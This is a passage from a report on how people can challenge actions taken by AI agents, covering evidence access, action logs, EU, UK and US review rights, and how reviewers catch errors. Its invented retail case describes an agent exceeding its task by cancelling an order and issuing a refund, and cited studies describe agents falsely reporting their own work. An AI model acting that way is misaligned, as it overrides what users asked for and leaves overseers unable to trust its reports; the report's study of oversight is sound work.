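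### Does access to evidence help people win?

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail. The person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason but no evidence to check it against. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or find a forum that has no standard for deciding. They may also win and still get no correction. Action records mainly address the lack of evidence.

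Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithms used in hiring, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a court judgment, an injunction or a regulator's finding against the defendant.

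This large difference doesn't show that access caused the success, as Stewart says. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, which would probably have won anyway. People who gain access and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it counts as a loss. The best-resourced challengers, such as government agencies, had access in every case that ended, so there are no similar challengers without access to compare them with.

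The way Stewart coded the cases adds to the doubt. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50. But being able to make such a claim also suggests a strong case. According to the case list, three of the challengers without access lost because of arbitration clauses, which can keep a dispute out of court whatever the evidence. Stewart also discusses cases involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as losses despite access, while the case list records no access for any of them. Reclassifying a few cases wouldn't remove the gap, but the 9% figure is based on only 11 cases.

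Access also doesn't help a challenger whose claim the law doesn't recognise. The challengers in all six platform cases had full access and lost. Stewart attributes the losses to Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Stewart's better argument for access is that fairness requires it. A challenge should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the challenger never saw the evidence. A good explanation is no substitute for the evidence itself. In the study, all four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost, though four cases are too few to prove much.

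According to Stewart, evidence lets a challenger verify that the system used the right information, compare their treatment with similar cases, and test whether different inputs change the result. An action record helps them verify the information. Comparison requires records of other customers' orders, which the retailer would have to anonymise. Testing requires the same policy and model version, which is one reason to record them. But an agent can behave differently each time it runs, so to learn much from a test, the retailer would have to repeat the address change many times on a copy of the order system.

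### Who should see what

Giving everyone the full record would expose other people's data and would not help most challengers, who would have to search through pages of technical detail. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of the same record for different readers, each with the same action identifier.

The user needs a record of the actions that had consequences, the current state, and what the company can still change. In the invented case, that is four lines of text and a contact. An auditor needs much more, including the policy and model versions, the agent's credentials, its approvals, and any occasion when a person overrode a control. An affected third party needs only the action that involved them, the authority the company claims for it, the company's name, and a way to get it corrected. A passenger whose seat was cancelled by someone else's agent doesn't need to see that person's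 messages, but does need an action identifier, because they may not be able to find the right process without one.

This arrangement is weak because the company writes the short version. It could leave out the scope of the agent's authority, for example, and the customer would never learn that the agent had exceeded it. An auditor should therefore be able to compare what the customer received with the full record. The company should also set the contents of each view before it knows which facts will be embarrassing.

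Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusal than companies may suggest. The customer's view of the cancellation doesn't reveal how the model works. Prompts, internal policies and the harness's code may be sensitive. For investigators who need to see them, Ezell and colleagues suggest secure arrangements, such as access on the company's premises. Stewart suggests licensed representatives for areas such as fraud detection, where telling the challenger how the system works could help people evade it.

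Privacy is a harder problem because detailed logs contain information about customers and employees who have no part in any dispute. Shi and DiFranzo warn that better records can increase surveillance without making it easier to get a mistake corrected. They recommend recording only what accountability requires and limiting who can read it.

### How long to keep records

Deleting records quickly protects privacy but may destroy evidence before anyone knows there is a problem. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. A retailer should keep its own logs, because its model supplier's could be gone by the time a customer notices a problem.

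Ezell and colleagues favour keeping records for a default period, which the company extends if an investigation becomes necessary, with longer periods for riskier work such as making purchases. Shi and DiFranzo also propose different periods for different kinds of action, and would preserve the relevant records as soon as a dispute begins. Stewart's proposal would require three years for the decisions it covers. A sensible compromise is to keep the short action record for years and the bulky prompts, traces and screenshots for months, or longer if somebody files a challenge.

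*aiAuthZ* allows personal data to be deleted without erasing log entries. It stores the sensitive content in encrypted form, separately from the facts that the chain covers. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and appends a note recording this. The chain still passes its check because it covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted copy. A digest of something short and guessable, such as a postcode, may still reveal it to anyone who tries every possibility, so the system should mix in a random value that it can later delete. After redaction, a challenger can still use the log to prove, for example, that the agent sent an email, but not what the email said.

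Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to Zhao, the Article 12 duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's order agent would probably fall outside both groups.

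Even where the Act applies, a company could comply with it and still have a log that is of little use to a challenger. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that the article doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection against tampering.

Companies will sometimes lose records by accident. In another of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving to new storage, and an auditor can no longer decide whether anyone approved an email sent in that hour. The auditor is right to report "undecidable", but that finding benefits the company, which then has no violation to answer for. For automated decisions, Stewart would presume in the challenger's favour if the organisation hasn't kept the version of the system that made the decision. The same presumption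 makes sense for missing action records, because only the company could have kept them.

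## Who has a legal right to a review

The customer can use the record of the cancelled shipment to show that the agent went beyond its task. But the retailer only has to review the case if it has promised to, or if the contract or the law gives the customer a right to a review.

Several laws give people a right to a review, though legislators were mostly thinking of refused loans and rejected job applications. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered automated decisions since 2018. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as food couriers, and EU countries must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rule on automated decisions.

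In the United States, individual states have passed the most detailed rules. From 1 January 2027, companies must follow Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) and California's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). California has also passed a law on discipline and dismissal at work, *SB 947* (2026, reproduced by CalMatters), which starts on 1 July 2027.

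| Law | Who may ask | What triggers the right | Deadline | What the reviewer must be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, made solely by automated means | One month; the organisation can add two more | Intervene and consider the person's objections | No fixed remedy; the person can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation |
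| AI Act, Article 86 | Individuals | A decision with such effects that relies on a high-risk AI system | None stated | No review required | An explanation |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through a platform, including the self-employed | A decision that an automated system took or supported | Two weeks for a written reply | Discuss the reasons; oversight staff must be able to override the system | Correction, or compensation if correction is impossible |
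| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Individuals | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | 30 days to acknowledge a complaint | Intervene and consider the person's objections | As under the GDPR |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | An adverse outcome in one of seven areas that an automated system materially influenced | 30 days for the company's notice; none for the review | Approve, modify or override the decision | Correction of wrong data; reconsideration where "commercially reasonable" |
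| California privacy rules | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | A significant decision in a listed area without human involvement | 45 days; the business can extend this to 90 | Interpret the output, consider the consumer's evidence and change the decision | An appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out |
| California SB 947 | Employees | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on an automated system | Notice together with the decision | Corroborate the output before the employer acts on it | A description of the employee's data; no right to an appeal |

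### Europe and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects for them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law allows it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, explain their side and ask for a human to intervene.

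The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a way to avoid the rule by putting an employee between the software and the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, since the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would owe nothing under Article 22.

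The same reasoning could apply to an agent that prepares a decision for someone else to sign. If an agent ranks job applicants and a manager nearly always interviews the top five, the ranking may well count as the decision. But an agent may produce dozens of intermediate results rather than a single output like a credit score, and *SCHUFA* doesn't settle which of them would count as decisions.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to learn the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A copy of the algorithm isn't enough, because the customer needs an explanation they can understand and use to contest the decision. Telling them how different data would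 have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The case was about the explanation rather than how serious a refusal has to be, although the small sum might encourage people with everyday disputes.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a human made the final decision, so long as the decision relied on a high-risk system. Many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring count as high-risk. The affected person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't let them demand that anyone reconsider the decision.

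The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But that chapter contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. The Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission proposed rewording that article in a separate bill in November 2025. The new wording would let a company rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

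The Platform Work Directive goes further for the people it covers. A courier can ask for a review of any decision that an automated system took or supported, even if a manager approved it. If the platform finds that the decision infringed the courier's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation. It must also change the system or stop using it if necessary to avoid similar decisions. No other law in the table requires both a remedy and corrective action after a review. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account.

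The UK has moved in the other direction, and since February 2026 has allowed most significant automated decisions, relying on safeguards afterwards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform the person and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply whatever legal ground the organisation used, unless a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. A clerk signing whatever the software recommends should not count as meaningful involvement.

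### Colorado's right to reconsideration

Colorado's law repeals and replaces the state's earlier AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems more broadly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law's start.

The law covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. A consumer gets rights if a decision in one of these areas goes against them and an automated system "materially influenced" it. The system's output must have been more than a trivial factor and have affected the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. Unlike the GDPR, the law doesn't require the system to have decided alone. It covers an "action" as well as a decision, which makes it easier to apply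 to an agent that cancels a policy without announcing any decision.

Many organisations fall partly or wholly outside these rules. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the rules in their insurance business. Most of the rules also don't apply to health-care organisations regulated by US privacy law, except when they act as employers. The definition of a consequential decision excludes fraud prevention, which is one of the more likely reasons an automated system would block an innocent customer.

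After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to send a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. It also has to explain how the person can get more information, correct wrong data, and request a human review. The right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. A person can therefore have a wrong income figure corrected, but has to request a review to challenge a score they think is unfair if the data behind it is accurate.

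The requirements for the reviewer are good. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's main factors and limitations. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". For a dismissed worker, this should mean reading the shift records and messages rather than checking that the software calculated the worker's score correctly.

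A company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. An employer that rejected 20,000 applicants could argue that reviewing each one on request would cost too much, even though those applicants are the most likely to need the right. The law also sets no deadline for finishing a review. The Attorney General must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027 and could settle both points.

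Only the Attorney General can enforce this law. Consumers can't use it to sue a company that refuses them a review, although they keep any rights they have under other laws. If a violation can still be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the Attorney General acts. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period, which is due to end for all companies in 2030. The legislature gave the state's legal department $46,190 for the budget year ending June 2027, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the office will probably concentrate on companies that routinely refuse reviews, and a consumer with a single complaint may get no help.

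### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it. The second phrase means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
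- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose an agent recommends suspending 80 employees and a manager approves the whole list in ten minutes. The manager has the authority and may understand the recommendations, but can't have analysed 80 files in that time. The business has therefore made the decisions without human involvement, and the rules apply. They wouldn't apply if the manager had read each file and removed several names.

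The test covers agents, although the definition doesn't mention AI. During the consultation, a commenter worried that companies would use this omission to claim an exemption. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition.

The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The main right they give consumers is to opt out of a business's use of the technology to make these decisions about them. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets the consumer appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider whatever the consumer submits, and filing the appeal must take only a few easy steps.

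A business can therefore offer an appeal instead of the opt-out, but a consumer can't insist on one. The opt-out does little for someone who has already received a bad decision. The business must stop processing their data with the technology within 15 business days, but the opt-out rule doesn't require it to decide the case again.

A business can refuse both options in hiring and admissions decisions if it uses the technology only to assess how well the person would perform, and if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. A rejected applicant will rarely know whether the technology works, so in practice the business is the first to judge whether the exception applies.

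The applicant can still request an explanation. The business must give its specific purpose for using the system, how the system processed the applicant's data, and how the business used the result. If a human took part without meeting the three-part test, the business must describe what that human did. The business can withhold trade secrets. In Europe, the Court of Justice requires such a claim to go to a regulator or court, which balances the competing interests, but these rules don't require that.

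Consumers who think a business has broken the rules can file a sworn complaint with the agency, which must tell them in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why. This gives complainants more than Colorado's law does, but the agency doesn't have to open an investigation.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision. It would have covered the use of a score as a key factor in a manager's choice. The law firm Manatt notes in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* that the final version is closer to the European focus on fully automated decisions.

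This narrower test has the advantage of encouraging businesses to involve a competent person in the decision before it harms anyone. But the affected person never meets that reviewer and can't correct a mistake that appears in every document the reviewer reads.

### A human check before dismissal

Under SB 947, a Californian employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must first corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use output that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

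The wording allows a rather weak check. The reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but may instead use only the data that went into the system. If a faulty badge reader recorded an employee as absent, a reviewer who checks only the badge data will confirm the error.

When the employer announces the decision, it must send a separate written notice disclosing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact. The employee can then request a meaningful description of the data about them that the system used. The contact has to be available for questions but doesn't have to reconsider anything.

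Earlier, stronger versions of the bill covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing a gig worker from an app, and gave workers a copy of their data from the previous 12 months. Some also let workers sue for damages. The enacted version covers only employees and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This should help them in a dispute over the human check.

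An employer's compliance with SB 947 can leave an employee with fewer rights under the privacy rules. Suppose that, after the cancelled order, the retailer's software identifies a warehouse worker as responsible for the lost parcel and recommends dismissing her. A review by a manager who understands the software, examines all the evidence and has the authority to disagree will satisfy SB 947. It will also meet the three-part test, so the privacy rules will no longer apply and the worker will have no right to opt out or appeal under them. In Colorado, she could still request a review, because the recommendation need only have materially influenced her dismissal.

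### How agent work fares under these laws

The customer in the invented case has much weaker rights than the warehouse worker. The agent cancelled the shipment without any human involvement, so the case would pass even a strict requirement that a machine decide alone. It fails because the harm is too small or falls outside the areas the law covers.

Under the GDPR and the UK rules, a lost order with a full refund probably doesn't have a "similarly significant" effect. It might if the parcel held medical equipment that the customer urgently needed. Retail isn't one of the seven areas that Colorado's law covers, and the law also excludes routine decisions, such as customer service triage, that don't materially influence access to those areas. In California, a shop that refunds a customer isn't normally providing or denying a financial service, even though the state's list of financial services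 includes "transmitting or exchanging funds". Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply either, because an ordinary order agent isn't a high-risk system.

In the EU or the UK, the customer can still use more general data rights, which don't depend on how serious the decision was. They can request a copy of their personal data, which should include the log entries about their order, and the retailer normally has a month to respond. If the log wrongly records that the customer asked for the cancellation, they can have that corrected. They would then have good evidence, but no right to make the retailer reconsider. To seek that, they would have to rely on the sales contract, consumer law or the retailer's own complaints procedure, or dispute a payment through their bank.

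A client who receives a bad report has an even weaker claim. Most of these laws protect individuals, so they exclude a company that commissioned a report. An individual client has a different problem, because a report on, say, the heat pump market isn't a decision about the client. What either client can demand depends on the contract and the acceptance criteria.

The law protects bystanders unevenly. If someone else's agent cancels a passenger's seat, neither American list covers the loss. In Europe, the passenger would have to show that the loss was significant, and may have no data-protection claim against the agent's user, because the GDPR doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal purposes. The passenger could make a claim against the airline, but the airline may only have followed an instruction that looked valid.

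A hotel guest may have a better claim to a review in California, where the rules define "housing" to include a sleeping place for temporary occupancy. If a hotel's agent cancelled the booking because it judged the guest to be a risk, the guest could be covered. If the agent cancelled because the hotel was full, the rules wouldn't apply, because they exclude decisions based solely on availability or payment. A guest who received only an unexplained cancellation email wouldn't know which had happened.

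All of these laws also assume that the person knows whom to ask, which Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, did not.

### Should more people have the right?

The best argument for wider rights is that these laws select cases by subject or seriousness, but an agent's mistakes aren't limited to those cases. The same mistake could cancel an order for a lamp, which is trivial, or for a wheelchair part, which is serious. Customers also rarely choose whether a company uses an agent. The company saves money by having fewer people watch each transaction, so it's reasonable to expect it to spend some of that money on correcting mistakes.

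In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 947, makes a similar argument about work, presenting human oversight as a way to prevent abuses while employers use AI to cut costs. A compulsory human check is easier to justify for dismissals than for deliveries, because an employer dismisses few people and each of them loses a great deal.

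The usual objection is cost, which depends heavily on when the human gets involved. In an invented example, a retailer's agent changes 50,000 orders a month. If 1% of customers ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time employee. Checking every change in advance would take a hundred times as long. A free right to review might attract far more requests, including some from people trying to keep both the goods and the refund. Even so, a right to a review on request is probably affordable in cases where human approval of every action isn't.

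Small businesses have a better case, because the owner may be the only person with the authority to review a decision. Overlapping rules add to the expense. CalChamber (2025), a business association, objected to California's draft privacy rules partly because, it said, they conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. SB 947 partly avoids overlap by treating its own notice as a substitute for similar notices under other state laws, but employers covered by the privacy rules must still follow those rules.

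Delay is harder to deal with because it can harm people who aren't part of the dispute. An employer that keeps a job open while a rejected applicant appeals also keeps the successful applicant waiting. A retailer that sets goods aside for one customer can't sell them to another. Lawmakers could limit this harm by letting the original decision stand during the review unless waiting would make a mistake impossible to fix.

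A sensible extension would base the right on what the person lost and whether the company can still remedy it, instead of on a list of sectors. For minor losses, the company could give a short explanation and let a junior employee correct obvious errors. Serious or irreversible losses would justify a reviewer who meets something like Colorado's standard. The deadline would also have to depend on the case. The retailer can reinstate the cancelled order only until the warehouse puts the goods back on the shelf, which might take two days. A customer who waited a month for a review could win and still not get the parcel.

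## Receiving, sorting and reviewing a challenge

The retailer in the invented case has about two days to reinstate the cancelled order. Its staff therefore have to register the customer's challenge, save the evidence and hold the goods before anyone decides whether the customer is right.

### Intake

People can't object to a change they don't know about. Suppose the agent's email mentions only the new address, and the customer learns of a $240 refund from their banking app the next morning. A notice should have listed all four changes and explained how to object. The order system should send this notice automatically, because an agent that exceeds its task may also omit the extra changes from its own message.

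The customer probably has only an order number. A member of staff opens a case, looks up the request and attaches all four actions to the case, even if the customer mentioned only the refund. If a bystander has no number, the company has to search by name, time or booking instead of sending the person away.

Next, staff copy the action records, the agent's prompts and reasoning traces, and the current state of the order, payment and warehouse systems. They do this before repairing anything, because a repair changes that state. The team that runs the agent shouldn't hold the only copy. Staff also suspend any scheduled deletion and ask the courier, the payment provider and the model supplier to keep their records.

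Staff then pause anything that could make the problem worse. The warehouse sets the goods aside, and the agent loses access to the order. The pause should be narrow, since stopping every address change over one complaint would delay thousands of other customers. If several people report the same problem in a day, the retailer has good reason to stop the agent from cancelling anything. Each pause needs a log entry and an end date.

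The time allowed for reviewing a challenge starts when the customer objects, not when somebody opens the case. The review needs two deadlines. The first is the moment when repair becomes impossible, and the second is for the full ruling. The retailer can pause the countdown to the second deadline while the reviewer waits for information from the customer, but only if the retailer can't get that information itself. Otherwise it could use such requests to stall.

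### Sorting

A challenge should go to someone who can answer the question it raises. These examples are invented:

| Challenge | Question | Where to look first | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You told me about a refund, but no money arrived" | Did the action happen as recorded? | The payment provider's record | A trained clerk |
| "I never agreed to cancel" | Did anyone with authority permit it? | The task's scope and the approvals | Someone with access to the authorisation records |
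| "You refused my return because you have the wrong date" | Was the agent's information right? | The source of the date | A clerk who can correct the data |
| "The report I paid for is poor" | Was the work good enough? | The acceptance criteria and the report | Someone who knows the subject |

One complaint can raise several questions. The customer disputes whether the agent had permission for the cancellation and the refund, and could also object that the email mentioned neither. A clerk who files the whole case under quality might reply that the agent changed the address correctly, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint.

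Software can help sort challenges. Akhtar and Freeman propose a system for labelling industrial data in which a model classifies easy items first and sends only uncertain ones through a full argument among agents. A reviewer can still move any item to the full process. A named person is responsible for the threshold for "uncertain", and the system stores that threshold with every decision it affects. The same safeguards make sense for challenges. The sorting software also shouldn't be able to reject a challenge, only to direct it to someone.

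### Enough to start a review, enough to overturn

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* separates two standards of evidence. Information meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the original decision.

The paper discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests in hiring. If he learned that a better test score would have got him an interview, that would be a good reason to review his rejection. To get it overturned, he would also have to show that his condition caused the low score but had little effect on how well he could do the job.

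In the invented case, the customer can meet the triggering standard by showing their own message, which asks only for a new address, and the refund they never requested. Overturning the cancellation requires evidence of the task's scope and of the lack of any approval, which the retailer holds. A company that demands this level of proof at intake will turn away people with good cases. A low triggering standard lets in some weak or dishonest challenges, but a clerk can dismiss most of them after a quick look at the record.

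The reviewer also needs to know what kind of error to look for. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* discusses decisions that depend on a fact nobody can observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender estimates the probability of repayment from what it knows about the applicant and approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold. The threshold reflects how much risk of a mistake the lender accepts.

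A decision is *epistemically contestable* if correct information, properly weighed, would warrant a different decision at the same threshold. Suppose a bank lends to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying. One applicant's file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, so the bank's model puts the applicant's chance at 84% instead of 95%. The applicant can contest the refusal without proving that they will repay, because the bank's own rule would have approved them if the file had been correct.

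A decision is *normatively contestable* if it is wrong about the fact itself. For example, a school may want to fail students who cheated. A professor may reasonably suspect a student based on the submitted text alone, but if the student wrote it honestly, the accusation is still wrong by the school's own principle. Drafts, handwritten notes or a version history could show this. The paper calls such material *overruling evidence* because it concerns something that played no part in the original decision. "Normative" has a narrow meaning here, since the paper doesn't address whether the school's principle is fair.

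The customer can contest the cancellation on both grounds, because a request for a new address didn't justify cancelling anything and the customer wanted the goods. In other cases, only overruling evidence, which shows that the decision itself was wrong, will help, and it won't be in the company's log. The challenge form should therefore let people attach new evidence, and the reviewer must be free to use it.

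### Checking the record or deciding again

A reviewer can check whether the record supports the outcome, or decide the case again without relying on that outcome. Checking the record is faster, and it is enough for the cancelled order because the scope and the tool call show that the agent exceeded its task. But it can miss errors in the evidence behind the record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors.

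The best direct evidence on this choice comes from online retail. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) studied appeals by sellers whom a large e-commerce platform had penalised. When one reviewer rejects an appeal, a second re-examines it. According to the paper, the second reviewer often reaches a different result because they took a step the first had not, such as checking an invoice or contacting a supplier.

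In one case, a customer received food three months past its expiry date. The first reviewer confirmed the complaint, investigated nothing else and ruled against the seller. Over the next 107 days, reviewers examined the seller's stock records, confirmed the warehouse conditions and verified the supplier. They found one defect and 4,523 sound transactions, and the seller won.

Du and colleagues analysed 27 appeals, of which 19 ended with the first decision overturned. The overturned cases involved 4.89 investigative actions on average, against 2.00 in the others. Deeper investigation may uncover more errors, but the comparison group has only eight cases. The causation could also run the other way, because a reviewer who finds signs of an error has a reason to keep investigating. A language model extracted the actions from written case notes, so reviewers who justified a reversal at greater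 length may appear to have done more. The paper also labels the same averages as the automated system's actions in one place, so it is unclear whose actions were counted.

The figure of 19 out of 27 also does not measure how often appeals succeed. During four weeks of live use on the same platform, human reviewers reinstated the seller in 48 of 136 cases.

This system allows three results: approval, rejection, and a request for more information that names the missing check. Reviewers of agent work should also be able to request more information, which is more honest than a rejection when nobody has looked at the evidence that would settle the case.

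Deciding afresh makes most sense when the loss is serious, the challenger has new evidence, or the dispute is about quality. In other cases, the reviewer can start with the record and investigate further if something in it seems inconsistent.

### How well people catch errors

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they notice what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to do the work. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the visible checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

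Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to believe a ruling.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the code, so giving reviewers more time might help less than these numbers suggest. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is a reason to choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject.

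A better display of the agent's work may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person used a standard interface for some answers and a new one for others. The new interface listed the task's requirements, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant step.

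Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence on a seven-point scale averaged 3.6 with the standard interface and 4.8 with the new one. The new interface based its marks on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

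*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research in this field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, and both experiments used such tasks. A reviewer in a dispute has an advantage over these participants because the challenger has told them what may be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily recognised faulty code when a failed check and a comment pointed to the problem. The reviewer should therefore read the customer's complaint first and the agent's explanation last.

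There is also a good case for hiding earlier verdicts from reviewers at first. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label 100 agent runs using the same information as an AI judge but without seeing its verdict, so they could not simply agree with it. A company can do this for a second review by asking the reviewer to write down a provisional view before opening the first ruling. The reviewer should still read that ruling before deciding, because it may contain a fact they missed.

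Hiding the earlier verdict from a reviewer doesn't make the reviewer independent. A manager who built the agent, or whose bonus depends on its success rate, still has a reason to uphold its work. The reviewer should come from outside that manager's team and have the authority to change the outcome, which California's test of human involvement also requires.

### One reviewer or several

One reviewer is enough when the answer is a fact anyone can look up. For questions of quality, a second reviewer shows whether the verdict depends on who reviewed the case. But two reviewers who accept most of the work they see will often agree by chance, so their agreement rate can be misleading.

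Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 outputs, so their agreement is 0.80. Each reviewer accepts 70% of the outputs. If they had decided independently at those rates, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the outputs and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree on 0.58 by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

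κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers achieve about half of the possible improvement over chance, which sounds much less impressive than 80%.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If both reviewers accept 85 outputs, both reject 5, and each alone accepts 5 of the remaining 10, agreement rises to 0.90 but kappa falls to about 0.44, because chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82. So it's best to report the full table along with kappa. Kappa also doesn't show whether either reviewer is right, since two reviewers who share a blind spot can have a high kappa while making the same mistakes.

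For an individual case, a company might use one reviewer for small losses and two for serious losses or disputed quality, with a third person to decide if the two disagree. The ruling should record the dissent. In some cases this will probably weaken the ruling and invite further complaints, but it shows the challenger how close the case was. If reviewers keep disagreeing about the same criterion, the company also learns that it needs to rewrite it.

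### Models as judges

A second AI model can review far more cases than people can, and it often agrees with human reviewers on narrow questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model judge matched a human on 96% of 941 decisions about an agent's work, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 3.3% of the decisions, almost as often as either run disagreed with the human.

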